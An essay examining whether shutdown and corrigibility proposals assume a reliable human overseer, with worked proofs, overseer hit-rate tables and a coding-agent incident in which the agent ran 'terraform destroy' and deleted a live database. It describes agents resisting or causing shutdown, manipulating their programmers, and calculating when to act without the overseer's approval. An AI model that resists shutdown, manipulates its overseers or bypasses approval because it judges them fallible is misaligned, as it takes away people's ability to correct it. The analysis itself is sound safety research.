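# Do corrigibility proposals assume reliable human overseers?

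## The shutdown problem and the person who supervises

A corrigible AI system tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015) because they worried that a capable system with mistaken goals might keep its programmers from fixing them. Most research since then concerns the system's goals and how to build it so that it does not resist shutdown. But a person or team, the overseer, also has to decide when to shut it down (papers also use operator, programmer, principal or H). Whether the overseer does that job well is a separate question from whether the system obeys.

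A small case from February 2026 shows that an agent can stop when told to even though its supervisor has made a mistake. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and records them in a "state file". Grigorev had changed computers and left that file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began to build everything a second time. When he saw a suspiciously long list of new resources, he told the agent to stop and asked why there were so many. The agent stopped and explained the cause.

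The agent then began deleting the duplicates, while Grigorev fetched an archive containing the old state file from his other machine. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it could not finish the job piece by piece and would run "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything the state file lists. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev (2026) writes that this looked logical because Terraform had made the duplicates and so should remove them. He let it run. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it a day later.

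Fortune (2026) correctly traced the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev caught the first symptom, and the agent obeyed him when he did. It had earlier advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the old, and he overruled it to save five or ten dollars a month. The agent did not resist shutdown, but the supervision failed. Grigorev missed the swap of the files, accepted a proposal because the reasoning sounded right, and misunderstood what the command would delete. Noticing, approving and understanding are different tasks, and people fail at them for different reasons.

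### Why an agent might resist

The 2015 paper considers an agent more inclined to resist shutdown. The agent pursues a goal by choosing whichever action scores best on it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so shutdown scores badly.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the agent expects 10 units of whatever it values if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down, and it puts the chance of a button press at 30%. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If the agent loses 1 unit by disabling the button, doing so is worth 9, so it disables the button without any malice or fear of death. Making shutdown more rewarding can instead give the agent a reason to cause the press. If shutdown is worth 12, leaving the button alone is worth 10.6, while making sure it is pressed, again at a loss of 1 unit, is worth 11.

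Soares and colleagues proved both halves for agents that have some costly way to shift the chance of a press. If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent pays to prevent the press. If it is too high, the agent pays to cause it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose to alarm the programmers. (One way to strike the balance, utility indifference, adjusts the reward so that both outcomes are worth the same to the agent.)

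They wanted more from a corrigible agent than a willingness to stop. By their definition, it does at least the following:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
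4. It keeps the programmers able to correct it and shut it down, even after it has built new subsystems or rewritten itself.

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that stops when someone presses a button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, passes the same behaviour on to any agents it builds, and otherwise gets on with its work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a shorter version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in which the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. Both versions specify only how the agent should behave, and neither requires anyone to press the button at the right moment.

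Researchers disagree about how much to worry that AI systems will resist shutdown. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that what helps with one goal may not help with the whole set. The catastrophe that a shutdown would avert would also badly damage many goals. The general argument that agents will resist shutdown therefore needs premises about what the agent values and how much, and it does not by itself predict what any particular system will do. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, interrupted seven recent models partway through software tasks and gave them a way to check that the request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests in three settings. These rates are low, though one model reached 11.7% in one setting. When models nearly always comply with a request to stop,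 more of the remaining risk depends on the person who has to make the request.

### People who watch machines

Human-factors research, a field older than AI safety, studies these supervisors as part of its work on the fit between people and equipment in technological systems. The field's term for Grigorev's position is supervisory control, in which a machine runs a process and a human sets goals, monitors and intervenes. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) trace the term to an analogy with a boss who gives staff general directives and gets summaries back. They had power plants, aircraft and factory robots in mind. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also acts on new information by itself, with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor, which describes a coding agent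 fairly well.

Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. Grigorev went through the whole cycle in one night. He planned a migration, instructed the agent, watched its output and intervened once; afterwards he took away the agent's permission to run commands. In *Automation*, a short statement on the field, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This is useful because an overseer can see that something looks odd and still not know what is wrong.

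According to the 1984 report, a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system at once, and may be unable to take in everything relevant to a decision even with full access to the information. Sheridan and Hennessy also note that the operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how trustworthy it is. An operator who distrusts a sound system wastes time on checks, but the dangerous error here is trusting an unsound one.

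Supervision can fail in several ways, two of which involve failing to notice problems. The vigilance decrement is people's tendency to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task ("vigilance" in psychology means sustained attention). Complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been right.

Automation bias mostly affects approval decisions. It is the tendency to follow an automated system despite contrary evidence, either by acting on a wrong recommendation or by doing nothing because no alarm has sounded.

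The remaining terms are about understanding. Mode confusion is a supervisor's false belief about which mode an automated system is in, and so about what it will do next, as when a pilot thinks the autopilot is holding altitude but it is descending. Grigorev's mistake about "terraform destroy" is similar, because the command did what it always does, but the file specifying what to act on had changed. The out-of-the-loop problem, which develops more slowly, is the loss of skill and of situation awareness (a working picture of what is going on) in people who have moved from doing a task to monitoring it.

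### Counting the overseer's mistakes

Many safety proposals rely on deference, the agent's choice to propose an action and wait for the overseer's decision instead of acting at once. How much protection this gives depends on two numbers. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the overseer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of good actions that the overseer wrongly stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, to an overseer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

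| | Overseer stops it | Overseer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All actions | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

This overseer is fairly careful, but three quarters of the stops are mistakes because good actions are so much more common than harmful ones. The overseer decides correctly 947 times out of 1,000. A person who approved everything without reading it would be correct 980 times, and would let every harmful action through. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless as a measure of oversight when harm is rare. The hit rate is also inadequate on its own, since a person who blocks everything scores 100%. An ideal overseer, who always knows what matters, judges it correctly and acts in time, has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero.

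Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a real hit rate for comparison. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these, or 13.6%. At that rate, the overseer in the table would stop about 3 of the 20 harmful actions and let 17 through. Ordinary users of the tool reject 3% of permission requests, so if nearly all requests are for safe commands, their false-alarm rate cannot be much above 3%. One would expect such low rates of both hits and false alarms from people who mostly click yes. The 13.6% figure may be too low, because the testers had no project of their own at stake and Anthropic published it while arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. But the true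 rate would have to be far higher for the ideal overseer to be a fair description.

### Where an assumption about the overseer can enter

Some proofs that an agent will accept shutdown depend on an assumption about the overseer. In some designs, the agent treats a human's command as evidence about what the human wants, so it has reason to obey only as far as the command is good evidence. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) notes in its review of earlier proposals that such an agent will follow a human who gives optimal instructions but may ignore a less rational one. Other proofs need no such assumption. The 2015 model of Soares and colleagues represents the programmers only as the probability of a button press given the agent's first action, so its theorems would still hold if a coin toss determined whether the button was pressed.

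A proposal can also assume a reliable overseer when it claims that shutdown will come when it should. For example, a design's proof may hold even if a coin toss decides whether the button is pressed, but the design is only about as safe as a coin toss unless someone competent holds the button. An agent may stop every time it is asked and still cause harm because nobody asked, which is how Grigorev lost his database.

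Carey and Everitt are unusual in writing the two requirements down separately. Obedience is a condition on the agent: if the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1. Vigilance is a condition on the human, and it has little to do with the psychologists' use of the word, so "formal vigilance" is a safer name for it. Write I for the information the human has, U for the human's utility if the agent carries on, U₀ for the human's utility if it shuts down, and H = 0 for a shutdown request. The human is formally vigilant if

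E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I] ⇒ H = 0.

Formal vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing is expected to be worse than stopping. If the agent also obeys these requests, and a third condition called caution holds (shutting the agent down does not itself leave the human worse off than some neutral level), then the human does not lose on average. The proof fails without formal vigilance, because the agent's obedience does not protect the human if the human never requests shutdown.

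The condition is lopsided compared with the table because it requires a hit rate of 100%, judged by what the human could know, but sets no limit on false alarms. A person who always requests shutdown satisfies it. It also doesn't specify what the human gets to see. If the swap of the state files had left no trace on Grigorev's screen, he might have met the condition and still lost the database. He writes that he did not notice the swap, which suggests that the evidence was visible. If so, he fell short of formal vigilance through an ordinary oversight.

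Critics argue that corrigibility proposals take a reliable overseer for granted, because the proposals show that an agent will stop on request but leave it to a person to make the request in time. Human-factors researchers have studied for decades how well people do this job, and their results give little reason to assume that the request will come.

The reply is that the idealisation is deliberate. Soares and colleagues wrote that they studied the button as a small formal model and did not expect to attach one to a real agent. If an agent would resist even an overseer who never errs, better overseers will not help, so it makes sense to work on the agent first.

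## Shutdown designs whose proofs leave the overseer out

Several results concern only the agent, namely whether it will stop on request and whether it has a reason to interfere with the request. These results hold however badly the overseer performs. But proofs that people also end up better off with an obedient agent assume that the overseer never makes a mistake.

### An agent with nothing to gain from the button

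In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o, which includes whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a last action a₂. The programmers appear only in p(o; a₁), the probability that the agent observes o after doing a₁.

The agent has two utility functions. Uₙ scores its ordinary task, and Uₛ scores shutting down properly. Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from Stuart Armstrong, joins the two with a correction term f:

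U = Uₙ if nobody presses the button

U = Uₛ + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

The correction f adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Whichever a₁ the agent picks, it then expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, so it gains nothing by changing the odds of a press. Once somebody presses it, the agent's last action can't change f, so the agent maximises Uₛ by shutting down.

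In the earlier example with made-up numbers (10 units for running, 2 for shutting down, a 30% chance of a press and 1 unit to disable the button), the agent disabled the button. With the correction, f is 8, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (2 + 8) = 10. Disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. The two values are still 10 and 9 if the chance of a press is 1% or 99%, so the agent would behave the same way whether the overseer was asleep or in a panic.

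The proof doesn't depend on a good overseer, but the design does nothing to help a poor one make better decisions. An agent that will give up nothing to lower the chance of a shutdown press will also give up nothing to raise it, even when a press would be right. Suppose someone had built Grigorev's agent this way, and warning about the swapped state file would have taken it a second's work. Unless its ordinary task rewarded warnings, it would have had no reason to give one. In their review of the technique, Carey and Everitt make the general point that it gives an agent no incentive to make sure it receives correct instructions.

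Soares and colleagues found two further faults in the design, which they present as an instructive failure. One is that the agent won't accept even a tiny loss on its ordinary task to make the systems it builds, such as software that runs heavy construction equipment, obey the shutdown button.

The other fault comes from how the agent scores its options. It acts as though nobody will press the button, so it judges an action by how well things go when nobody does. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the agent scores building the arm at 10 and builds it.

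The same reasoning can give the agent an incentive to modify its programmers. Suppose they tend to shut it down whenever it gets something that its flawed goal counts as very good news. The agent then leaves those cases out of its calculation, and it has a reason to make the programmers stop responding this way. Programmers who pressed the shutdown button at random would give it no such reason, so in this design an overseer can give the agent a reason to interfere by being attentive.

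### Interruptions that leave no mark on learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses a related worry about agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it has more incentive to stay in and sort. In worse cases, a robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

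Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. During an interruption the agent follows a fixed policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. The chance that an interruption starts after a history h is θ × I(h), where I is the interruption function (not the I used earlier for the human's information) and θ is a cap that rises towards 1 during training. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any function I and any interruption policy, some schedule for raising θ lets it learn to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

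"Any" includes a function that interrupts the robot whenever it does something useful, and one that never interrupts it. The trigger need not be a person, since one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples is a system that recognises when the robot is on the verge of a cliff. They note that I and θ model only what the agent does after a human presses the red button, not the probability of the press. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning together. It sets I to 1 for a pushed button and 0 for a released one, and again takes the push as given.

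Whether an agent qualifies depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they update the estimate using the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if the agent didn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took. When a person forces a robot to stop, Q-learning still updates the previous step as if the robot had taken its best action, so in the long run the interruption doesn't affect the values it learns. Sarsa includes the forced stop in its update, so a robot using it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it.

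Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, and they fixed Sarsa by having it learn from an action it would have chosen itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, groups policy-gradient methods with Sarsa. Developers use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so the result for Q-learning doesn't automatically carry over to those models.

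The guarantee is also algorithm-specific and asymptotic, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), meaning it concerns where learning ends up after unlimited training. In the meantime, the cap θ sometimes stops the button from working. For the most general agent that Orseau and Armstrong treat, the proof uses θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t. With natural logarithms, a press at step 1,000 would take effect at most 86% of the time, and a press at step 1,000,000 at most 93%.

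This work does rely on a competent human designer. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already given the agent a correct reward function, and ask only whether interruptions will spoil what it learns. But an agent that learns nothing from an interruption has to be interrupted again next time. The warehouse robot keeps going out into the rain, and somebody has to keep fetching it. If that person misses one rainy trip in twenty, the robot will keep getting wet at that rate for as long as it works there.

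### Wanting a shutdown and asking for one

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when we want it to. He writes that a button would achieve this if it always worked, if it stayed within our control so that we could press it whenever we wanted, and if the agent always responded. This treats wanting a shutdown and asking for one as nearly the same thing. But a person who hasn't seen what the agent is doing won't yet want to stop it. Thornley does acknowledge another idealisation about people, that all humans want the same things, which he says is false.

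His three theorems require nothing of the overseer. The agent assigns probability g to the button being pressed if it doesn't interfere. It can lower that probability to f by trying to prevent a press or raise it to h by trying to cause one, and only the order f < g < h matters. The First Theorem applies to an agent that meets six conditions, such as having consistent preferences and thinking one step ahead. If the agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed, it will try to cause one.

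The Second Theorem suggests that such preferences are hard to avoid. Thornley imagines an agent that can find from 0 to 5 facts and prefers finding more, in both short and long runs. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6. According to the Third Theorem, a patient agent will also give up some success now to manipulate the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Neither result depends on how reliable the overseer is.

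Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents that have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. *The Veto Variable* points out that such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective, so it would not have to learn it from a human's orders. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents like this to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents scored close to the maximum on the experiment's own measures. But they choose at random between short and long runs, even when the long run offers far more coins, and Thorstad thinks this is a serious drawback. Neither side of that dispute discusses the human's reliability.

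It does enter in Thorstad's objection to the First Theorem. Nobody in Thornley's model ever asks the agent to stop. If somebody did, Thorstad argues, many agents would take the request as a sign that carrying on might be catastrophic, and would then prefer to shut down. This is plausible, but it makes the agent's compliance depend on how much the request tells it, and a request from someone who is often confused tells it less. (The off-switch game is the standard model of that dependence.)

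Of these designs, the one Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose in *Shutdown-seeking AI* relies least on a human monitor. They would give an AI system its own shutdown as its only final goal and then put obstacles in the way. To guard against hacking, for example, designers would lock the shutdown button in a safe that can be opened by cracking its codes, and offer the system access in exchange for finished work. A system that can't hack would do the work to get access, but if it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down. Nobody would need to be watching, and Goldstein and Robinson count the reduced need for direct monitoring as an advantage.

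But someone has to anticipate the dangerous capability. A safe that opens to hackers does nothing about a system that has learned to forge documents. The system could also still get itself shut down through people. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the button, and Goldstein and Robinson give the example of a system meant to make cute animal pictures that makes disturbing ones so that someone will turn it off. They answer that this is a safe way to fail, and that the developers can start again with a version that has less to gain from misbehaving, perhaps because shutdown comes slowly and leaves it too little computing power to keep up the manipulation.

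That seems right for disturbing pictures, which anyone would notice. It is less reassuring if the system does real damage to get attention. In this design, people can err by pressing the shutdown button too readily, since every time they give in, the system achieves its goal and the work stops. Goldstein and Robinson also accept that their system might resist attempts to change its goal, so it would not be fully corrigible.

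### An agent that always asks

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, keeps the human in the loop at every step. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a yes or no. It scores five things in order of priority:

1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible side effects
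5. doing its task

Nayebi sets the weights so that the agent can't make up for a loss on the safety terms by doing better at its task. Waiting scores +1 on the deference term, and acting or switching off scores −1, whatever the human says next, so the best policy is always to propose and wait. Nayebi notes that this holds however information is divided between the agent and the human, and even if the human chooses rationally only part of the time. A longer version of the proof covers many rounds and addresses the construction-equipment problem by requiring any copies the agent creates to inherit the same five terms.

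The drawback is that the agent must ask the overseer about every action. The agent behaves well whatever the overseer answers, but the outcome depends on those answers. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the single-step criteria for corrigibility and still leave the human worse off on average, and that an agent can benefit the human without meeting them. The next proposition recovers the benefit by assuming that the overseer always says no when acting is expected to be worse than stopping. This assumption is formal vigilance, and the proof cites Carey and Everitt's result.

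Nayebi also allows for a trained agent that only approximates the design. The chance of a failure is then at most a constant times the agent's error, and the human's expected loss is at most B times that chance, where B is the largest value the task can have. But this calculation counts only failures by the agent, which are acting without asking, switching itself off, lying or doing something irreversible. It doesn't count a human approving a harmful proposal, because formal vigilance has already ruled that out. The introduction refers to "mild human vigilance assumptions", but "mild" seems the wrong word for a condition that an overseer must meet on every proposal.

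### The missing premise

Carey and Everitt put the premise in plain sight. Let S = 0 mean that the agent has shut down, along with anything it has built. Let C = 0 mean that the human meets the formal vigilance condition, and C = 1 that the human does not. H = 0 is again a shutdown request, and U and U₀ are the human's utility with and without the agent carrying on. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if three things hold:

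- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
- Formal vigilance: P(C = 0) = 1
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0

The "do" means that someone sets the request by hand, so the agent has to obey even requests that the human would never make. Caution rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down would always do harm, in which case a vigilant human would never need to request shutdown.

Their Proposition 6 states that a shutdown instructable agent has E[U] ≥ 0, so the human does not lose on average. The proof divides what the human might see into cases where carrying on is expected to be worse than stopping, and cases where it isn't. In the first kind, formal vigilance guarantees that the human requests shutdown and obedience guarantees that the agent complies, so the human gets U₀. In the second, carrying on is expected to be at least as good as U₀. The average over all cases is therefore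 at least E[U₀], which caution guarantees is at least zero.

Utility indifference does not ensure the human vigilance that this proof requires. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent built with this technique obeys the requests it receives, leaves the human vigilant and is cautious, but only under several conditions. The main one, which they call a bridging assumption, is that an agent pursuing its task as though nobody will press the shutdown button happens to leave the human vigilant. Soares and colleagues did not need this assumption to prove that the agent stops, but it is needed to conclude that the human benefits.

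Carey and Everitt don't allow even a slightly careless overseer, and Theorem 14 shows why. It uses a test of control called non-obstruction, which considers what would happen if the human's values changed, and their behaviour with them. The agent passes if the human would still do at least as well with it as by shutting it down. The theorem proves that an agent passes for every change that leaves vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. If the human lapses in even one rare situation, some possible values make that situation so bad that the human would do better to shut the agent down. This is true however rare the lapse is, so the human has to be vigilant with probability one.

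Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this is strict and expect some existing methods to fall short of it. They leave to future work the question of when something close to vigilance would be safe enough. They also say that needing constant supervision is a drawback and may make the approach impractical in some settings.

Their alternative, "shutdown alignment", requires the agent to stop whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. A cautious shutdown-aligned agent benefits the human even if the human isn't vigilant. But it can achieve this by ignoring people. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user says, yet still shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what the user values. A user who only wanted it to obey would be worse off than with no chatbot. They also prove that a shutdown-aligned agent has to rely on a vigilant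 human if it is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down and is unsure enough of the human's values.

### What a lapse costs

As an illustration, suppose an agent obeys every request to stop, but its overseer is imperfect. The agent works through 10,000 episodes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, so about 10 are harmful. If the overseer misses a share m of the harmful episodes, independently each time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.001m)^10,000.

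| Share of harmful episodes missed | Expected number let through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 30% | 3 | 95% |
| 86.4% | 8.6 | 99.98% |

The last row uses the miss rate of Anthropic's paid testers. An overseer who misses only 5% of harmful episodes would be much better, but would still have a 39% chance of letting something harmful through. To lower that chance to 1%, the overseer could miss only one harmful episode in a thousand.

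The independence assumption matters because a real overseer may have a blind spot and miss every harmful episode of one kind. In the extreme case, the overseer has a 30% chance of missing all the harmful episodes and otherwise catches them all. The chance that at least one gets through is then only about 30%, but when that happens, about ten get through.

Proposition 6 also keeps some value when the overseer sometimes fails. If δ is the chance that a harmful episode gets through, and L is the average loss when one does, the same proof gives E[U] ≥ −δL instead of E[U] ≥ 0, so the severity of the harm matters a great deal. If an ordinary episode is worth 1 unit and the overseer misses 5% of harmful episodes, the agent is worth running if a harmful episode costs less than about 20,000 units. If the overseer misses 30%, the limit is about 3,300. An agent that occasionally deletes a recoverable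 database might well meet that standard, but a small δ gives little assurance about an agent that could cause a catastrophe.

Making the agent safer also helps. If only one episode in 100,000 were harmful, an overseer who missed 30% of harmful episodes would have a 3% chance of letting one through in 10,000 episodes. But the overseer might grow complacent when nearly every episode is harmless, and miss more than 30%.

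## The off-switch game, where deference depends on the overseer's judgement

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes an agent that tries to do what a human wants, doesn't know exactly what that is, and treats the human's use of the off switch as evidence. It doesn't disable the switch, because a human who presses it probably has a good reason. Its obedience therefore depends on how well it thinks the human judges, and it wouldn't stop if a coin toss decided whether the switch was pressed. An agent built with utility indifference would stop even then, because it gains nothing by preventing or causing the press.

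The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It acts at once and bypasses the human, for example by disabling the switch.
2. It proposes the action and waits. The human then presses the switch or lets the robot go ahead.
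3. It switches itself off.

Switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is the human's utility, so one number in each cell gives the payoff for both:

| | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Robot proposes and waits | 0 | U |
| Robot acts at once | U | U |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's decision matters only in the top row. Write π(U) for the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is then

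Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. If Δ is positive, the robot defers. If Δ is negative, the robot decides without the human, acting at once if the action looks good on average and switching itself off if it looks bad.

### A human who is always right

Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who allows the action when U is at least zero and presses the switch when U is negative. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. When the action looks good on average, Δ is the chance that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is, which is the expected harm the human prevents by pressing the switch.

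In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Alice refuses in the other 40% of cases, avoiding an average loss of 20.

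Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob still asks, as the theorem requires, but his incentive to ask has fallen from 8 to 0.5, so a small change in the assumptions could remove it.

One such change is to make the human's answer random. If the answer is unrelated to U, waiting yields U some of the time and 0 the rest, which on average can't exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike. The robot learns nothing from it and has no reason to stay exposed to it.

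Making the robot certain of U, the value of its action, can also remove its incentive to defer. According to Corollary 1, such a robot has a reason not to wait for the human unless the human is rational. If it is sure that the action is worth 10 and expects the human to approve 99% of the time, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 10, so it acts. Even with a perfect human, the robot is indifferent between waiting and acting.

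The rational human of Theorem 1 is an ideal overseer, who meets a stricter standard than formal vigilance. The human here simply knows U. (*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption, and its robot never defers to a human who knows less than it does.)

### A human who errs when little is at stake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption of a rational human untenable in many situations. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. A realistic robot therefore has to allow for human error, and they model the error with a "noisily rational" policy:

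π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how poor the human's judgement is. The human is rational at β = 0, and their choice approaches a coin toss as β grows without limit. In between, the human makes mistakes mostly when the action's value is close to zero.

Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to wait when its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C)

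- σ² is the robot's uncertainty about what the action is worth.
- E[π̇] is the average slope of π, or how much more willing the human becomes to approve an action as it gets slightly better. It is a rough measure of the human's discernment.
- |μ| is how good or bad the action looks to the robot on average.
- Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, which means that the human overrides the robot's best guess.

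The formula follows from a standard identity for a normal variable, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π̇]. For an action that looks good, subtracting μ, the value of acting at once, leaves σ²E[π̇] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the chance that the human presses the switch. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U, the action's actual value. The second is the expected loss if the human pressed the switch at random.

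For example, when an action has a mean value of 1 and the human has β = 1, the robot's choice depends on σ. If σ is 1, Δ = 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125, so the robot acts without asking. If σ is 2, Δ = 0.562 − 0.352 = 0.210, so the robot asks. The human is equally fallible in both cases, but the less certain robot has more to learn from the human's answer.

Designers can make a robot too uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

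### Hits and false alarms in the game

An experimenter can't observe an overseer's β directly, but can count how many harmful and harmless actions the overseer stops. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) brought the game closer to such counts. They considered the normal distribution and the β formula unrealistic and replaced them with five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's probability of choosing correctly in each case. These numbers determine the robot's best move, whatever distribution its beliefs follow.

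The two probabilities of choosing correctly are the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate under other names. The following derivation is not taken from the literature on the game, though it is a special case of Wängberg and colleagues' result. Suppose an action gains G with probability p and loses L otherwise. The overseer has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, and a stopped action is worth 0. Then:

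- Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L.
- Proposing and waiting is worth p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − h)L.

If the action looks good on average, acting at once is the alternative to beat, and subtracting it gives

Δ = (1 − p)hL − pfG.

So the robot defers when **(1 − p)hL > pfG**, meaning the harm the overseer averts outweighs the good they block. The overseer in the earlier example of 1,000 actions stopped 16 harmful ones and 49 good ones. The robot should defer to that person if 16L is more than 49G, which requires a harmful action to do at least about three times as much harm as a good one does good.

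Neth's version of the hotel example can be used to check the formula. Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, with an average gain of 45 if she does and an average loss of 5 if she doesn't. Alice gives a misleading answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel, so h = 1 − ε and f = ε. The condition becomes 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5 > 0.9 × ε × 45, which fails once ε exceeds about 1.2%, the same figure Neth reaches by a different route. Rob therefore should not defer to Alice even if she answers correctly 98% of the time.

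The next table uses p = 0.99, G = 1 and L = 10, so acting at once is worth 0.89. The last row uses the 13.6% hit rate of Anthropic's paid testers and, as a rough false-alarm rate, the 3% rejection rate of its ordinary users.

| Overseer | h | f | Harm averted | Good blocked | Δ | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most harm | 90% | 5% | 0.0900 | 0.0495 | +0.0405 | Defers |
| Misses most harm | 30% | 5% | 0.0300 | 0.0495 | −0.0195 | Acts alone |
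| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Blocks everything | 100% | 100% | 0.1000 | 0.9900 | −0.8900 | Acts alone |
| Coding-agent users | 13.6% | 3% | 0.0136 | 0.0297 | −0.0161 | Acts alone |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the robot defers only if the hit rate is above 49.5%.

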